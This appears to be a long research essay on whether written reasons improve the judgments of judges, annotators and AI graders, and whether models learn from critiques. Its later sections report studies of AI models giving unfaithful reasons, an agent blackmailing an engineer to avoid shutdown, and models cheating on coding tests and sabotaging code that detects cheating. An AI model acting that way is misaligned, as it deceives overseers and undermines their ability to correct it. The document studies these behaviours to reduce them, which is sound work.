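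Katz and Zamir compared AI models with people on legal cases that may have no correct verdict. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, requiring GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give reasons barely changed their decisions. Giving them precedents also made little difference. The models largely ignored whether the result was fair when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. People tended to balance the two.

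This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for mathematics. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake can find it by working through the problem. But a model that applies every rule strictly because its instructions say so has no such mistake to find, and will probably apply the same rule after writing out its reasoning. Giving reasons also has little room to change verdicts that are already nearly unanimous. Asking the models to predict what a judge would decide, or to consider sympathy for the people involved, made them somewhat less rigid. If a grader applies a guideline too strictly, changing its instructions may help more than asking it to explain itself.

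The models were also much more consistent than people, both with one another and with themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* likewise found that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave more consistent sentences than 123 retired judges in two invented criminal cases. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each sentence with the judges' average. That may be a sensible standard for sentencing, but it would also penalize a grader for noticing something most of the judges missed.

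## Are the stated reasons real and sound?

A written reason can be useful even if writing it doesn't change the verdict, as long as people can rely on it. An auditor who wants to know how a grader works needs a faithful reason, meaning one that influenced the verdict. Training a model requires a sound reason, meaning one that is correct and relevant, and the model can learn from it even if something else decided the verdict.

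Suppose a grader prefers answer A to answer B because A sounds confident, but writes that B gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol. If B's figure is wrong, the stated reason is sound but not faithful, because it isn't why the grader preferred A. Admitting to liking A's confidence would have been faithful, but the reason would have been unsound, since a confident answer can easily be wrong.

Faithfulness, or whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict, is harder to check than a fact like a boiling point, because nobody can see directly what moved a person or a model to decide. Researchers usually change one detail of a case, keep everything else the same and compare the verdicts. If a more confident tone changes the grader's choices and the grader never mentions tone, its stated reasons are incomplete. This method takes many cases and rarely shows what decided any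 single one.

### What judges leave out

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Some judges received a precedent that helped the defendant, and others received one that hurt him. Legally irrelevant details also made the defendant more sympathetic in one version than in the other. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants.

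The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Only 32 judges took part, according to Spamann and Klöhn's working paper, so the experiment may have missed a moderate effect of the precedent. But chance alone would produce such a large gap between the defendants less than one time in a hundred.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools and found the opposite result. The students' decisions followed the precedent and not their sympathies. So if a student and a judge each wrote that they had followed the precedent, the student's statement would more likely be faithful. When Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, it followed the precedent, as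 the students had.

In a preregistered study, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy on the decisions, but at best weak evidence that the law affected them. An opinion that cites the law may therefore not reflect the judge's actual reasons, even when there is no sign of bias towards either side.

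Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges to find out how judges justify biased rulings. They found that judges may stretch or narrow legal concepts, argue about whether a law applies, find or deny that one event caused another, and draw different conclusions from the same facts. In one case, which Katz describes, a landlord let a tenant move in late. Judges awarded the tenant more money when they read that the landlord had poor moral character.

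Foreseeability shows how such a ruling can look legitimate. Suppose a landlord must pay only for losses he could have foreseen, and his tenant, left without a flat, spent a week in an expensive hotel. A judge who dislikes the landlord can write that anyone would expect the tenant to need a hotel, while a judge who likes him can write that nobody would expect such an expensive hotel. Each judge can give an arguable reason without mentioning the landlord's character.

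AI overseers use even vaguer words, such as "clear", "helpful" and "thorough". An annotator who marks down an answer because they dislike its politics can say that it "doesn't fully address the question", which is true of most answers to hard questions.

To measure how often people admitted to such influences, Katz asked 329 legal practitioners to decide four cases and briefly explain each decision after giving it. In one case, passengers could claim $400 if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane had left the gate 7 hours and 55 minutes late and taken off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. Some practitioners read about a passenger who rarely complained and had suffered a real inconvenience, and others about one who tried to get compensation for anything he could. Practitioners were more likely to side with the first passenger.

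Across the four cases, only 36 of 1,316 explanations, or about 3 percent, cited the details meant to arouse sympathy. Removing those 36 hardly changed the results. Katz thinks it more likely that the practitioners didn't notice the influence, but can't rule out that they noticed it and kept quiet. Either way, "a flight commences when it takes off" is a sound reading of the rule, so a reviewer who checked only the argument would find nothing wrong.

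Sympathy swayed these practitioners less when they had to follow a rule's plain meaning. An overseer who must cite a sentence in the guidelines probably also has less room to rationalize than one who can appeal to what a developer would have wanted.

These experiments don't show that the stated reasons had no effect. A judge may consider both the precedent and the defendant but mention only one. The written reason is then true but incomplete, which can mislead an auditor almost as badly as a false one.

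### Nearly forty years of explaining jury strikes

American jury selection shows what happens when the law demands reasons from people who may have a strong motive to hide the real ones. Each side may remove a certain number of prospective jurors without explanation, using peremptory strikes. In a Kentucky burglary trial, the prosecutor used his strikes to remove all four Black people in the pool, and an all-white jury convicted James Batson, who was Black. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not remove jurors because of their race.

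The Court enforced this by requiring reasons. A defendant who objects to a strike must first point to circumstances that suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason, and the trial judge decides whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but warned that any prosecutor could easily come up with a neutral reason and that judges were poorly equipped to second-guess it. He wanted to abolish peremptory strikes.

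In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Court made giving a reason even easier. A Missouri prosecutor had removed two Black men from the jury panel, saying he didn't like their hair and that their moustaches and beards looked suspicious. A federal appeals court required a reason to have some plausible connection to jury service, but the Supreme Court held that the prosecutor's explanation need not be "persuasive, or even plausible" so long as it is race-neutral. The judge can still count a silly explanation against the prosecutor when deciding whether it is genuine. But the judge must then find that a lawyer discriminated on purpose, often with little evidence except the lawyer's manner.

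In 2007 the psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton tested how well this procedure could work. They asked undergraduates, law students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor with one strike left in the trial of a Black defendant. One prospective juror was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was an advertising executive who distrusted statistics. Photographs showed one as Black and the other as white, and Sommers and Norton varied which. Participants struck the journalist 77 percent of the time when he was Black and 53 percent of the time when he was white. They rarely mentioned race when they explained their choice.

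Out of every 100 participants who saw the Black journalist, about 53 would presumably have struck him whatever his race, and his race was decisive for another 24. All 77 can say that he had written about police misconduct, which is a sound reason for a prosecutor to worry about him. That reason is faithful for most of them and incomplete for the rest, and a judge who hears it cannot tell which is which.

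Occasionally a prosecutor's own files show whether the stated reasons were real. In a Georgia murder trial in 1987, prosecutors removed every Black person who could have served and gave a long list of reasons for each. They said one woman was too young at 34, but they accepted a white juror who was 21. Years later the defendant, Timothy Foster, obtained their notes through a public records request. The prosecutors had highlighted the names of Black prospective jurors in green and put them on a list of "definite NO's". The Supreme Court ruled for Foster in 2016.

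In 2018, Washington's Supreme Court adopted a rule that doesn't depend on such discoveries. A judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer who knows that bias can be unconscious could view race as a factor, so nobody has to prove what the lawyer was thinking. The rule also presumes that several common reasons are invalid, including that a juror distrusts the police or lives in a high-crime neighbourhood. A lawyer who wants to remove a juror for seeming inattentive or hostile must raise the behaviour in time for the judge or the other side to confirm it.

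California passed a similar law in 2020, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022. It sets a somewhat higher bar, a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would view race as a factor. It also requires judges to consider only the reasons the lawyer actually gave, much as the Chenery rule does for courts reviewing federal agencies' decisions.

Both states have largely stopped trying to work out whether a particular reason is faithful. As a result, judges will sometimes reject a reason that is both faithful and sound, since a juror who distrusts the police may well be harder for a prosecutor to persuade. A developer could similarly refuse labels that rest on "tone" unless the annotator quotes the offending words, but would then lose the judgments of annotators who object to an answer's tone and can't pick out a phrase.

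### How a court caught a pretext

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. It still blocked the decision because the reason he gave "seems to have been contrived".

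The explanation looked adequate on its own, but other records showed that it was not the real reason. Ross had started working on the question within about a week of taking office in early 2017, and showed no sign of being interested in voting rights. His staff then looked for a department to request it, trying the Justice Department's immigration office and the Department of Homeland Security before Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff helped shape the letter in which the Justice Department finally asked for the question. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

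Most of this came from more than 12,000 pages that the government had left out of its original file. Courts rarely see such material because they normally review a decision on the record the agency provides, and look into an official's motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. The Court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones, and that this alone doesn't invalidate a decision. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason.

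The case supports both sides of the argument about requiring reasons. Ross had to give a reason, gave a false one, and might not have been caught if the emails had stayed private. But because he gave a specific reason, his opponents had a claim to check against the emails. If a company's annotators say they favour chatty answers because they "help the user explore the question", the equivalent evidence would be internal messages about advertising revenue, which an auditor would need the power to demand.

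### When somebody else writes the reasons

Judges who wrote their own reasons before deciding were less influenced by an irrelevant bribe, but Liu found that delegating the writing, much as American judges have law clerks draft their opinions, reinforced their biases. A judge who decides the case and hands over the writing may never discover that the opinion "won't write", meaning that the decision can't be justified on paper. The clerk might, but a clerk who has been told the outcome has good reason to make the argument work.

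According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024), judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, make an initial decision, have a language model write reasoning to support it, and then revise the text into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect judges to keep working this way even as AI improves, because the judge remains accountable for the decision. They worry that this process will make judges more certain of what they already believed.

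In an interview for HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu said it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", and that this might give judges fewer chances to reflect. Liu and Li tested this worry in an experiment with real judges, but the evidence was mixed. The danger is plausible, and the earlier result on delegation supports it, but nobody has shown how large it is when an AI model does the writing.

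It may soon affect many cases. The journalist Zheng (2026) reports that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system. Zheng also reports that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That is about three per working day, which leaves little time to rewrite a fluent draft.

The AI model's draft may well be sounder than one a hurried judge would have written, with fewer missed statutes and clearer logic. But the judge decided the case before the draft existed, so it is faithful only if it happens to match the judge's own reasons or the judge rewrites it until it does. The court could ask the judge to record those reasons in a sentence or two before seeing the draft. A reviewer could then compare the two, and a large difference would at least be grounds to ask whether the draft reflects why the judge decided as they did.

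Annotation tools could create the same problem. Suppose an annotator picks answer A and then sees a "suggest a reason" button. The AI model will write something favorable about A, the annotator will probably accept it, and the dataset will fill up with well-written reasons that describe the model's assessment of A. The developer would learn more if the tool wrote the best case for answer B and asked whether the annotator still preferred A.

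### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

An AI grader can also reach the right verdict and support it with a bad critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. The grader correctly picks the first answer but says that both are factually correct and that the first is better structured. The human annotator picked the first because the second contained historical errors.

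The researchers, at the Chinese company Alibaba, measured how often this happens. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each grader's critique matched the human annotator's. In their summary, 20 to 30 percent of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, but some graders had higher rates, including 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a small model trained specially for grading.

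Arithmetic explains why the numbers can be so large. Suppose a grader understands 60 percent of the pairs it sees and flips a coin for the rest. It gets the 60 percent right, plus half of the remaining 40 percent, so it is right 80 percent of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Guessing succeeds far less often on a mathematics problem with a thousand possible answers. If a model understood 60 percent of such problems and guessed at the rest, fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that correct answers to mathematics problems rarely came with invalid reasoning.

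Reversing the same arithmetic gives a prediction of a grader's accuracy. If a share L of its correct verdicts are lucky coin flips, its accuracy should be 1/(1 + L). The table compares that prediction with the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured on HelpSteer3.

| Grader | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques | Accuracy if all of these were luck | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 79% | 82% |
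| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 75% | 80% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 69% | 65% |

The results roughly fit what we would expect if each model guessed whenever its critique was flawed. Claude did better than that, perhaps because some of the critiques marked as flawed made valid points that the human annotator hadn't mentioned. The small model did worse, which suggests that it sometimes followed a misleading cue rather than just guessing.

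When developers train a grader with bare verdicts, the reward for a correct verdict also reinforces the critique that came with it, even if the verdict was a lucky guess. With the 60 percent grader, a quarter of those rewards would go to critiques written without understanding the answers. The grader could learn to praise structure whenever it can't tell which answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to pay extra for a critique that matches the human one. The reward R is:

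R = −1 if the output is not in the required format

R = 0 if the verdict is wrong

R = 1 + λ × R_process if the verdict is right

R_process is 1 if the similarity between the two critiques is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns no bonus, because the researchers found that it almost always comes with a bad critique. When they removed this restriction, the grader became less accurate.

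To measure similarity, another AI model, GPT-5 mini, lists the core points in each critique, leaving out minor complaints, and counts how many match. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the grader's points that match) with recall (the share of the human's points that the grader found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human made two core points and the grader made three. If one of the grader's points matches one of the human's, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.4 and the grader gets no bonus. If two match, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8 and the grader gets the bonus.

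The researchers first rewarded recall alone, and the grader learned to write too many criticisms, which made it more likely to include the right ones. Under F1, it later learned to repeat the same criticism, so they had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training comparisons had human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the grader changed. In an earlier trial, giving the bonus only where human critiques existed had worked worse than giving no bonus.

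Adding the bonus raised a small grader's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8 percent, but the seven results don't average to that.) The gain was modest, but accuracy improved on every test. The critiques changed more, with the grader using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for one trained on verdicts alone. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. When its verdict was correct, its critique was flawed less often than those of similar-sized graders.

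All of this depends on a measure that the researchers checked against only 49 examples they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini's similarity scores agreed with the hand labels in 42 of them, or 86 percent. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 93 percent. Comparing critiques worked much better than asking an AI model directly whether a critique was correct. When GPT-5 mini was asked directly, it agreed with the hand labels in only 24 of the 49, about as often as random guessing would.

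A match with the human critique is also an imperfect sign of soundness. Two people can reject the same answer for different good reasons, and annotators, like judges, may not write down their real reasons. If an annotator preferred an answer for its confident tone but wrote "more accurate", the grader would earn its bonus for repeating the rationalization. The bonus also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a grader could learn to write what an annotator would have written while basing its verdict on something else.

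### What moves an AI grader

In 2025 Arash Marioriyad, Mohammad Hossein Rohban and Mahdieh Soleymani Baghshah tested AI graders in much the same way as Spamann and Klöhn tested judges. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. Without changing the texts, they added labels describing one as written by an expert, a person or an AI model, or as dating from 1950 or 2025.

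The labels changed the verdicts. Both graders preferred texts labelled as new, and ranked texts attributed to experts above those attributed to other people, with those attributed to AI models last. The effects were larger for creative writing, where quality is harder to define. Yet the graders' explanations discussed the content and almost never mentioned the labels. It might be reasonable to trust an expert's answer to a medical question, but a faithful grader would then give that as its reason for choosing the answer.

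AI graders may be subject to different hidden influences from those that affect judges. GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character in Posner and Saran's experiment, but a developer who tests a grader only for human biases could miss its preference for anything dated 2025.

Models that reason at length before answering don't necessarily disclose more. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a grader built on them would write its reasons in the same way. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

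Developers can rerun the same grader from the same starting point, which no one studying judges can do. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. The same test would work on a grader that writes its critique before its verdict. A developer could change "B gives the wrong boiling point" to "B gives the right boiling point" and let the grader finish. If it still picks A, that sentence probably didn't decide the verdict.

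If the grader switches to B, the sentence did matter, but other things may have mattered too. A's confident tone might have led the grader to search B for mistakes and overlook the ones in A. To check, the developer would have to rewrite A in a more hesitant tone, keep the facts the same and run the comparison again. Developers can easily run thousands of such tests, but each one can reveal only an influence that someone thought to test.

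## Do AI models learn more from reasons than from verdicts?

In most training, a model can't learn directly from even a sound critique, because it never receives the critique. Developers who want to use written feedback can choose among several methods, which differ in how much of the text remains when the training program adjusts the model.

Experiments that compare written feedback with scores are easy to misread. Suppose a teacher writes on a pupil's sum, "You forgot to carry the one. The answer is 52." If the pupil does better the next day, the explanation may have helped, but so may the answer or the chance to try again. Written feedback on AI models' answers often combines all three, so a fair test has to separate their effects.

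### The grader gets the reasons and the model gets a score

Reasons can help even when the model receives only a score, if they make the grader a better judge. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using tasks that have no right answer and that few people are qualified to evaluate.

In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for research proposals on AI alignment. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human experts. Because expert judgments are supposed to be scarce, a grader built from the small model did the routine scoring. The expert judged a fresh batch of answers from time to time to keep the grader up to date.

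Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took roughly 100,000 judgments and raised the stories' scores by 39 points on a 100-point scale. They then measured how much of that improvement they could recover with methods that used fewer judgments. For example, a method that raised the scores by 31 points would recover about 80 percent.

| How the grader learned to judge | Stories | Experiment plans |
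|---|---|---|
| From the expert's instructions alone | 8% | 39% |
| From a rubric based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| From training on the expert's full feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

For stories, training the grader on full feedback closed the whole gap with a third as many expert judgments as direct training used, and about 80 percent of it with as few as a twentieth. For experiment plans, it closed the whole gap with a tenth as many. Rubrics closed much less of the gap, and for the plans they were no better than the expert's instructions alone.

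The story experiment tested the value of reasons most directly. Ye and Benton trained one grader on the expert's scores without the comments, using as much data as their largest run with comments. Within 200 training steps of every update, the story-writing model had learned to exploit this grader, and the grader's scores kept rising while the expert's opinion of the stories fell. The grader trained on both scores and comments resisted this exploitation much better. Another grader, trained on the comments without the scores, did as well as one trained on both.

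A short story has no right answer that the comments could reveal, so this is good evidence that the words themselves helped. But the grader trained on scores produced its number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first, and Ankner, Paul and colleagues had already found that writing a critique before scoring makes reward models more accurate. Training a grader to write its own assessment but learn only from the expert's scores would separate the effect of the comments from the effect of writing first. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, with an AI model as the expert.

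They also tried to make each explanation more useful by choosing which answers the expert should discuss. For graders that received the feedback in their instructions, picking the answers on which grader and expert disagreed most worked no better than picking at random. A developer who can collect only a few explanations may do just as well choosing the answers at random.

### The model revises its answer after a critique

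In another method, the developer shows the model a critique of its answer, asks it to try again and trains it on the new answer. The first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI worked this way, with the model criticizing its own answer based on a written principle. The critique affects what the model writes, but the developer can discard the critique before training.

Reasons could help most with problems that the model never solves, because when every attempt gets the same score, the scores don't favour any answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail scores. Its results stopped improving after about 120 steps, and training on eight times as many problems made no real difference. At its best, the trained model still failed all four attempts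 on 29 percent of the training problems.

The researchers then gave the model feedback on those failed attempts and let it try again. Sometimes they told it only that its solution was incorrect, and sometimes they added the right answer. The most detailed feedback was a step-by-step critique of the solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also trained models with each kind of feedback in separate runs, using a method they call Critique-GRPO, and tested the resulting models on eight sets of questions.

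| Feedback | Failed problems then solved | Average test score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | – | 42.7% |
| "Incorrect" | 7% | 44.6% |
| "Incorrect" and the right answer | 7% | 45.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55% | 47.1% |

Giving the model only the right answer didn't help it solve the problems it had failed, even though it could in principle have copied the answer. So although the critiques sometimes include the answer, that alone doesn't explain why they work. In the paper's example, about a sphere inside a cone, the critique identifies the equation that ignores a condition of the problem, then explains the correct method and states the final answer. The first part is a reason for the verdict "incorrect", while the rest teaches the model how to solve the problem. The experiment doesn't show which part the model needed.

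The gain from training is even harder to attribute. Critique-GRPO has the model revise its first answers only when all of them are wrong. It adds a revision, preferably a correct one, to those answers and trains on the whole group with ordinary scores. It also gives extra weight to correct revisions that the model would have been unlikely to write unaided.

Training with critiques ended 4.4 points ahead of training with scores, but 2.0 of those points were gained when the feedback was only the word "incorrect". Those 2.0 points must come from the second attempt and the other changes to the training, because "incorrect" gives the model no more information than a score of zero. Adding the right answer raised the result by another 0.7 points, and replacing that answer with the full critique added 1.8 more. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, the written feedback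 raised the average by only 0.6 points, while the extra weight for unlikely revisions raised it by 3.1. The extra weight has no effect without revisions, so critiques may contribute more than 0.6 points.

More than four-fifths of the 4.4 points also come from two short mathematics contests. Correct answers rose from 16 to 25 out of 40 on one and from 4 to 6 out of 30 on the other. The average gain on the other six tests was about one point. A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, gained 3.8 points overall, about two-thirds of it from the same two contests. Critiques probably help, but it is uncertain how much.

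Two other results support the view that the critiques' content matters. When the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, training became unstable and the model got worse. Qwen3-8B also did almost as well with its own critiques as with GPT-4o's (68.1 against 68.3 percent), which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from a stronger model's knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why critiques should speed up learning. A solution has L steps, and at each step the model chooses among S options, one of which is right. In the worst case, finding the solution takes:

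Pass or fail only: about S^L attempts

A critique that locates the first mistake: about L × S attempts

A critique that also corrects the mistake: about L attempts

With five steps and ten options at each, the number of attempts is 100,000, 50 or 5. Savings on this scale are unlikely in practice, because real models don't guess at random, most problems have more than one good solution, and critics make mistakes.

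The argument also supports reasons less than it seems to, because much of the benefit people credit to reasons could come from more detailed verdicts. Process supervision locates the first mistake without explaining it, and Tayal and colleagues report that it works substantially better than scoring only the outcome. A correction also adds information, as the 52 did for the pupil.

### The model trains with the critique in front of it

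A developer can also leave the critique in the training text. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the critique before the question and trained the model to write the answer that had received it. For example, if an answer was correct but full of unnecessary code, the model learned to produce it after a critique that said so. Over many examples, the model learned which kinds of answer go with which critiques. A user can then put a favourable critique before a new question to prompt the model for an answer that fits it.

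In mathematical terms, the model learns a probability of this form:

P(answer, given the question and the comment) ∝ P(answer, given the question) × P(comment, given the question and the answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely the original model was to write the answer, and the second is how likely the grader was to make that comment about it.

For example, take a model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time, and a grader that praises 90 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. Praised correct solutions make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the total, and praised wrong ones make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the model learns this pattern perfectly, asking it for a praiseworthy solution will produce a correct one 0.18/0.26 of the time, or about 69 percent. If the grader praises 40 percent of wrong solutions instead, the figure drops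 to 36 percent, so the method's success is limited by the accuracy of the comments.

Luo and colleagues compared their method, which trains a model on written comments, with training on scores. The same AI grader, GPT-5-nano, produced both the comments and the scores. The untrained model averaged 27.0 percent on five mathematics tests. Training on scores raised this to 38.4 percent and training on comments to 38.7 percent, effectively a tie. On three tests of general reasoning, the model trained on comments averaged 47.8 percent. Training on scores alone gave 43.9 percent, or 47.5 percent if the model first trained on a selection of correct answers.

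So comments can replace scores in this kind of training, but they didn't clearly teach the model more mathematics. The method also depends on verdicts more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers used only questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, took one answer of each kind, and used the grader's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

Comments did give users more control. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained model got 68.5 percent right when the comment in front of the question was favourable, and 17.1 percent when the comment described an incoherent and unfocused answer. A comment that mentioned superfluous code made the model include code 74 percent of the time, up from 23 percent with the favourable comment. A model trained only on scores can't learn to avoid a specific fault on request.

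### From comments on answers to general principles

Developers can also collect many reasons and condense them into principles, which they use to train models on questions nobody has commented on. This discards most of the individual comments but could make their content apply much more widely. Bell and colleagues did this with the dataset that includes the flurk answer. A language model rewrote each annotator's reason as a principle, grouped similar principles, summarized each group and kept the ones that best predicted the annotators' choices.

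They showed 51 people a list of ten principles made this way and another ten that a language model had inferred from the choices alone. For their own use, 41 people preferred the list that drew on reasons, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated it higher, 2 rated it lower, and 6 rated the two lists equal.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of asking annotators for reasons, because half of the principles on the winning list came from PRISM, the separate survey about AI's values, while the other list used no survey. When participants explained their preferences, 70 of the 102 explanations mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured the winning list. Annotators had rarely raised those subjects. Fairness came up in 0.7 percent of their reasons, compared with 11.5 percent of the survey answers, and safety came up in 2.5 percent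 of their reasons, compared with 10.7 percent of the survey answers.

So the survey, rather than the annotators' reasons, may well explain why the list won. Bell and colleagues would have needed a third list, made from annotators' reasons without the survey, to find out. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, without knowing which list each came from, the winning list's principles averaged slightly lower on all nine questions. The difference on fairness was statistically significant (4.08 against 4.33 out of 5).

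The researchers also trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small model, on each list. The two models performed about equally on a broad test of knowledge (62.4 and 62.1 percent) and on a test of social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the model trained on the winning list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for the other model. Again, safety principles from the survey could easily explain this difference.

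### Explaining the rules themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards explaining their principles to their models in 2026. Until then, Anthropic had trained Claude on a list of standalone principles. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's new constitution as teaching Claude how to think and not just what to do. The constitution keeps some firm rules for high-stakes cases, but mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. One of its principles is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model that has learned this reason could apply it to a kind of monitoring that no rule mentions.

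In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. Both documents show what the companies expect explanations to do, but they aren't evidence that explanations do it.

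Anthropic tested this question in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), starting from invented situations in which a model can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, an AI agent learns from emails that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

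The researchers generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI system in a similar situation did the right thing. Training the model on them reduced the rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then produced new examples by instructing the AI system to think about honesty, rules and its own uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The AI system behaved properly in both the old and new examples, but it was more likely to explain why in the new ones. Training on the best set of new examples reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The results were similar when every set contained 8,000 examples, so the difference wasn't due to the amount of data.

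In the most efficient training set, a user asks for advice about an ethical problem and the AI system gives a thoughtful answer. This set worked as well as one 28 times as large that put the AI system itself in dilemmas, and the model trained on the smaller set also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent.

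This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn something from reasons that it doesn't learn from correct actions. But the instructions improved the conduct in the examples as well as the explanations. In one of the better examples, the AI system also records the problem openly and looks for a proper channel to raise it. Kutasov and colleagues didn't report a set of examples that paired the same good actions with irrelevant reasons, which would have shown how much the explanations contributed. Anthropic was also testing its own methods on its own models.

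The reasons in these examples are part of the text that the model learns to write, like a worked solution in a textbook, rather than an overseer's reasons for a verdict. The results therefore support explaining rules and showing good reasoning more directly than they support making annotators justify each choice. Developers could still use an overseer's reasons to write such examples. If a reviewer rejects a deletion because nobody could undo it, the developer can write examples in which an AI system considers whether an action is reversible.

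Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories that describe AI systems behaving well and their reasons for doing so. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories didn't deal specifically with blackmail. The effect of the reasons is hard to separate from the effect of extra information, because the documents describe a character that the model may have known little about.

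### The same reward under a different description

A few words in the instructions can change what a model learns from a reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, for example by making a program quit before the tests could fail. The models learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. Some tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating.

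The researchers then repeated the training with one added line telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated nearly all the time and got the same rewards for it, but their misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that models learn to ignore what people want when they are rewarded for forbidden cheating, but learn only how to pass these tests when the cheating is permitted.

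Kutasov and colleagues describe a related effect with good behaviour. One of their instructions told the AI system to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training reduced misbehaviour more when this instruction came before examples in which the system behaved well anyway. The model presumably learned to behave well even under pressure to do otherwise.

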